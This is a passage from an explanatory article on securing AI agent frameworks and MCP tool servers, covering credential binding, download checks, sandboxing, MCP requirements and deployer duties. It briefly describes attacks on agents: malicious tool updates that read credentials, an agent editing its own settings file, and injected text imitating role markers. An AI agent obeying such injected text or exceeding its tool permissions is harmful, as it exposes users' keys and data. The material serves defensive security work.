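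MCP has a similar rule for login credentials. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which describes the 28 July revision, clients must store credentials under the identity of the authorization server that issued them and must not use them with another server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, explains that this makes a system less likely to accept a credential meant for another. The rule doesn't cover API keys for model providers, which MCP doesn't handle, but a framework could apply the same principle to them.

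### One function for every other request

Frameworks also download attachments, measure images and fetch pages for tools. If each feature has its own download code, a fix in one leaves the others vulnerable. A shared function can apply Pydantic AI's address checks to every download and prevent DNS rebinding by connecting to the exact address it checked.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends similar checks for login-related addresses. It also advises developers not to write their own IP address checks, because attackers use unusual encodings that such code often misses. Pydantic AI's blocklist had such a gap. Some companies have legitimate tools on internal addresses, so the operator needs a way to permit those hosts individually.

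Tool schemas can also cause network requests, because a JSON Schema can refer to another schema at a web address, which a validator might fetch automatically. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids automatic fetching unless someone has turned it on. The ban also supports the registry's hash check, since otherwise a server's operator could change the referenced schema without changing the approved definition.

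A schema can also expose data through HTTP headers. In the July revision, a server can mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header, which network equipment can use to route the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises server developers not to mark passwords, API keys or personal data, because intermediaries can read the headers. A malicious or careless developer might mark the passport number anyway. The mark is part of the schema, so adding it changes the hash, but the person who approves the change has to know what the mark does.

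### Tool processes with few privileges

A program normally inherits the permissions and environment variables of the program that started it. If the travel assistant starts a hotel server without restrictions, that server may be able to read the model provider's API key, the database password and every saved conversation, none of which it needs to search for hotels.

A framework can start the hotel server with only the hotel service's key in its environment. The operator can run the server in a container or under a separate user account, with read-only access to its own code and no access to other folders. Network rules can limit it to the hotel service's address. The assistant's other tools should run in separate sandboxes so that a compromised hotel server can't read the payment tool's key.

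With these limits, the malicious update in Kan and colleagues' credential test would probably have failed, because the tool had no need to read the credentials or contact the attacker's server. Isolation would help less against an update to a booking tool, which must be able to place orders. The new code could place an extra order through the same address with the same key.

Isolation also works only for code in a separate process. LangChain and Semantic Kernel usually run a developer's own functions inside the application, where a flaw such as the one in Semantic Kernel's search filter gives an attacker all of the application's permissions. Moving those functions into separate processes makes calls slower and requires the developer to pass data to and from them as plain values. This is worth doing for a function that runs generated code, but hardly for one that compares two dates.

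### What MCP requires and what it only recommends

MCP's documents use "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that an implementer may set aside with good reason. The table lists the rules from the July 2026 specification and the project's security guidance that are most relevant to frameworks.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Show the full command and get approval before starting a local server | MUST, for clients with one-click set-up |
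| Run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges | SHOULD |
| Tell clients that the tool list has changed | SHOULD, for servers that support such notices |
| Ask the user to approve a changed tool | No specific rule |
| Keep tools with the same name apart | SHOULD |
| Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted | MUST, unless the server is trusted |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | SHOULD |
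| Never fetch parts of a schema from the network automatically | MUST |
| Block private addresses when fetching login-related data | SHOULD |
| Use login credentials only with the authorization server that issued them | MUST |
| Check a tool's inputs on the server | MUST |

The first requirement came from a proposal, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, after VS Code and Cursor had already added such dialogs. It covers only one-click set-up, so it doesn't apply when an agent edits a settings file, as Windsurf's did, or when a stranger types a command into Langflow's settings page. A framework needs protections beyond the requirement to cover those cases.

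The rule on annotations prevents a common mistake, in which a server's read-only label can lead a client to skip the confirmation step. According to the Model Context Protocol post, a tool without annotations counts as potentially destructive by default, but clients vary in how strictly they apply this. The maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that guarantees should come from network controls or sandboxing.

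The Model Context Protocol specification suggests resolving name collisions with a server prefix, like the labels in the registry above, and warns against using the server's self-reported name as that prefix.

The July revision also removes session IDs from the protocol, so an outsider can no longer use a guessed session ID to send a false tool change through a server that supports only the new version. Servers that need to remember something, such as a half-finished booking, now return an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, checking on every call that the user is allowed to use that identifier. A framework can't do this for someone else's server, and a server that skips the check could let one traveller open another's booking.

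According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, who have twelve months to prepare. Older clients and servers will therefore remain in use for some time, and a framework that supports both versions still needs the protections for session IDs.

The NSA published its guidance in May, before the revision, so some of its criticism of sessions is out of date. Its criticism of changes after approval still applies, because under the revision servers should announce a changed tool list, but clients don't have to get fresh approval.

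### What remains possible after each control

| What outside input decides | Control | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| An object's type | Read plain values, then build only named classes | Put false text into a permitted object, such as a message |
| A tool's existence or definition | Explicit registration and approval tied to a hash | Change a remote tool's code, or get a malicious update past a reviewer |
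| Code or a file path | Keep arguments as data, check the full path and isolate the process | Misuse the files and commands that the tool legitimately needs |
| The destination or credentials of a request | Take endpoints from the operator, bind keys to hosts and check other addresses | Send data through an approved host, for example in a public post |
| A message's role | Assign roles in code and escape text that imitates role markers | Persuade the model with text that has the correct label |

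In most of these cases, the attacker misuses a permission that the application needs. Origin labels can block only some of this misuse.

### What a library can enforce and what only the deployer can

A library can enforce any rule that depends only on data passing through its own code. It can refuse a class that isn't on its allowlist, a duplicate tool name, a changed hash or a host that doesn't match the key. It can also make the safe behaviour the default, so that it stays on unless a developer deliberately turns it off. LangSmith's SDK does this for public prompts, but LangGraph's strict mode for checkpoints is still off by default.

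A library can't verify that a tool's author is honest, and it usually can't determine whether a string came from a developer or a stranger. It also can't protect its own settings from someone who has taken over the server. The shared-responsibility rule in the LangSmith advisory on OSV sets roughly the same limits on what a library is responsible for.

The MCP project also acknowledges, in a statement quoted by the NSA, that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the latest specification leaves those security choices to hosts, clients and servers. The project's claim is true of consent, because no message format can make a program show a dialog. It is less convincing for changed tools, because the specification could require clients to compare a tool's old and new definitions,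 just as it already requires them to reject certain malformed ones.

Some duties therefore fall to the deployer, however good the library is:

- keep administration pages away from strangers, and turn off automatic login
- decide which servers, prompts and model endpoints to trust
- protect the settings, the approved hashes and the checkpoint database from changes by users or the agent
- set up containers, user accounts and network rules, which need permissions that a library doesn't have
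- install patches and read their notes, because a fix may need a setting as well as an upgrade
- keep logs that record the tool definition and the endpoint for each call

The network rules are a useful check on the library itself. The Model Context Protocol guidance suggests that operators consider an egress proxy, a server that carries all outgoing traffic and blocks forbidden destinations. Tool code with a flaw or a hidden action may bypass the framework's checked download function, but its requests still have to go through the proxy.

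The NSA's advice is also mostly for deployers. It recommends choosing MCP servers that are still maintained, since many popular ones have been abandoned, and applying an organization's strictest code review to them. It recommends running servers locally where possible and listing approved ones in an internal registry. Running a server locally lets the operator hash its code, which isn't possible with a remote server, but it puts the program on the operator's machine, so the server needs a sandbox.

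On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agentic AI from six security agencies in five countries, and named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. Such guidance doesn't bind private companies. A small company that installs Langflow for a short experiment is unlikely to read it, so the safety of that installation will probably depend on the library's defaults.
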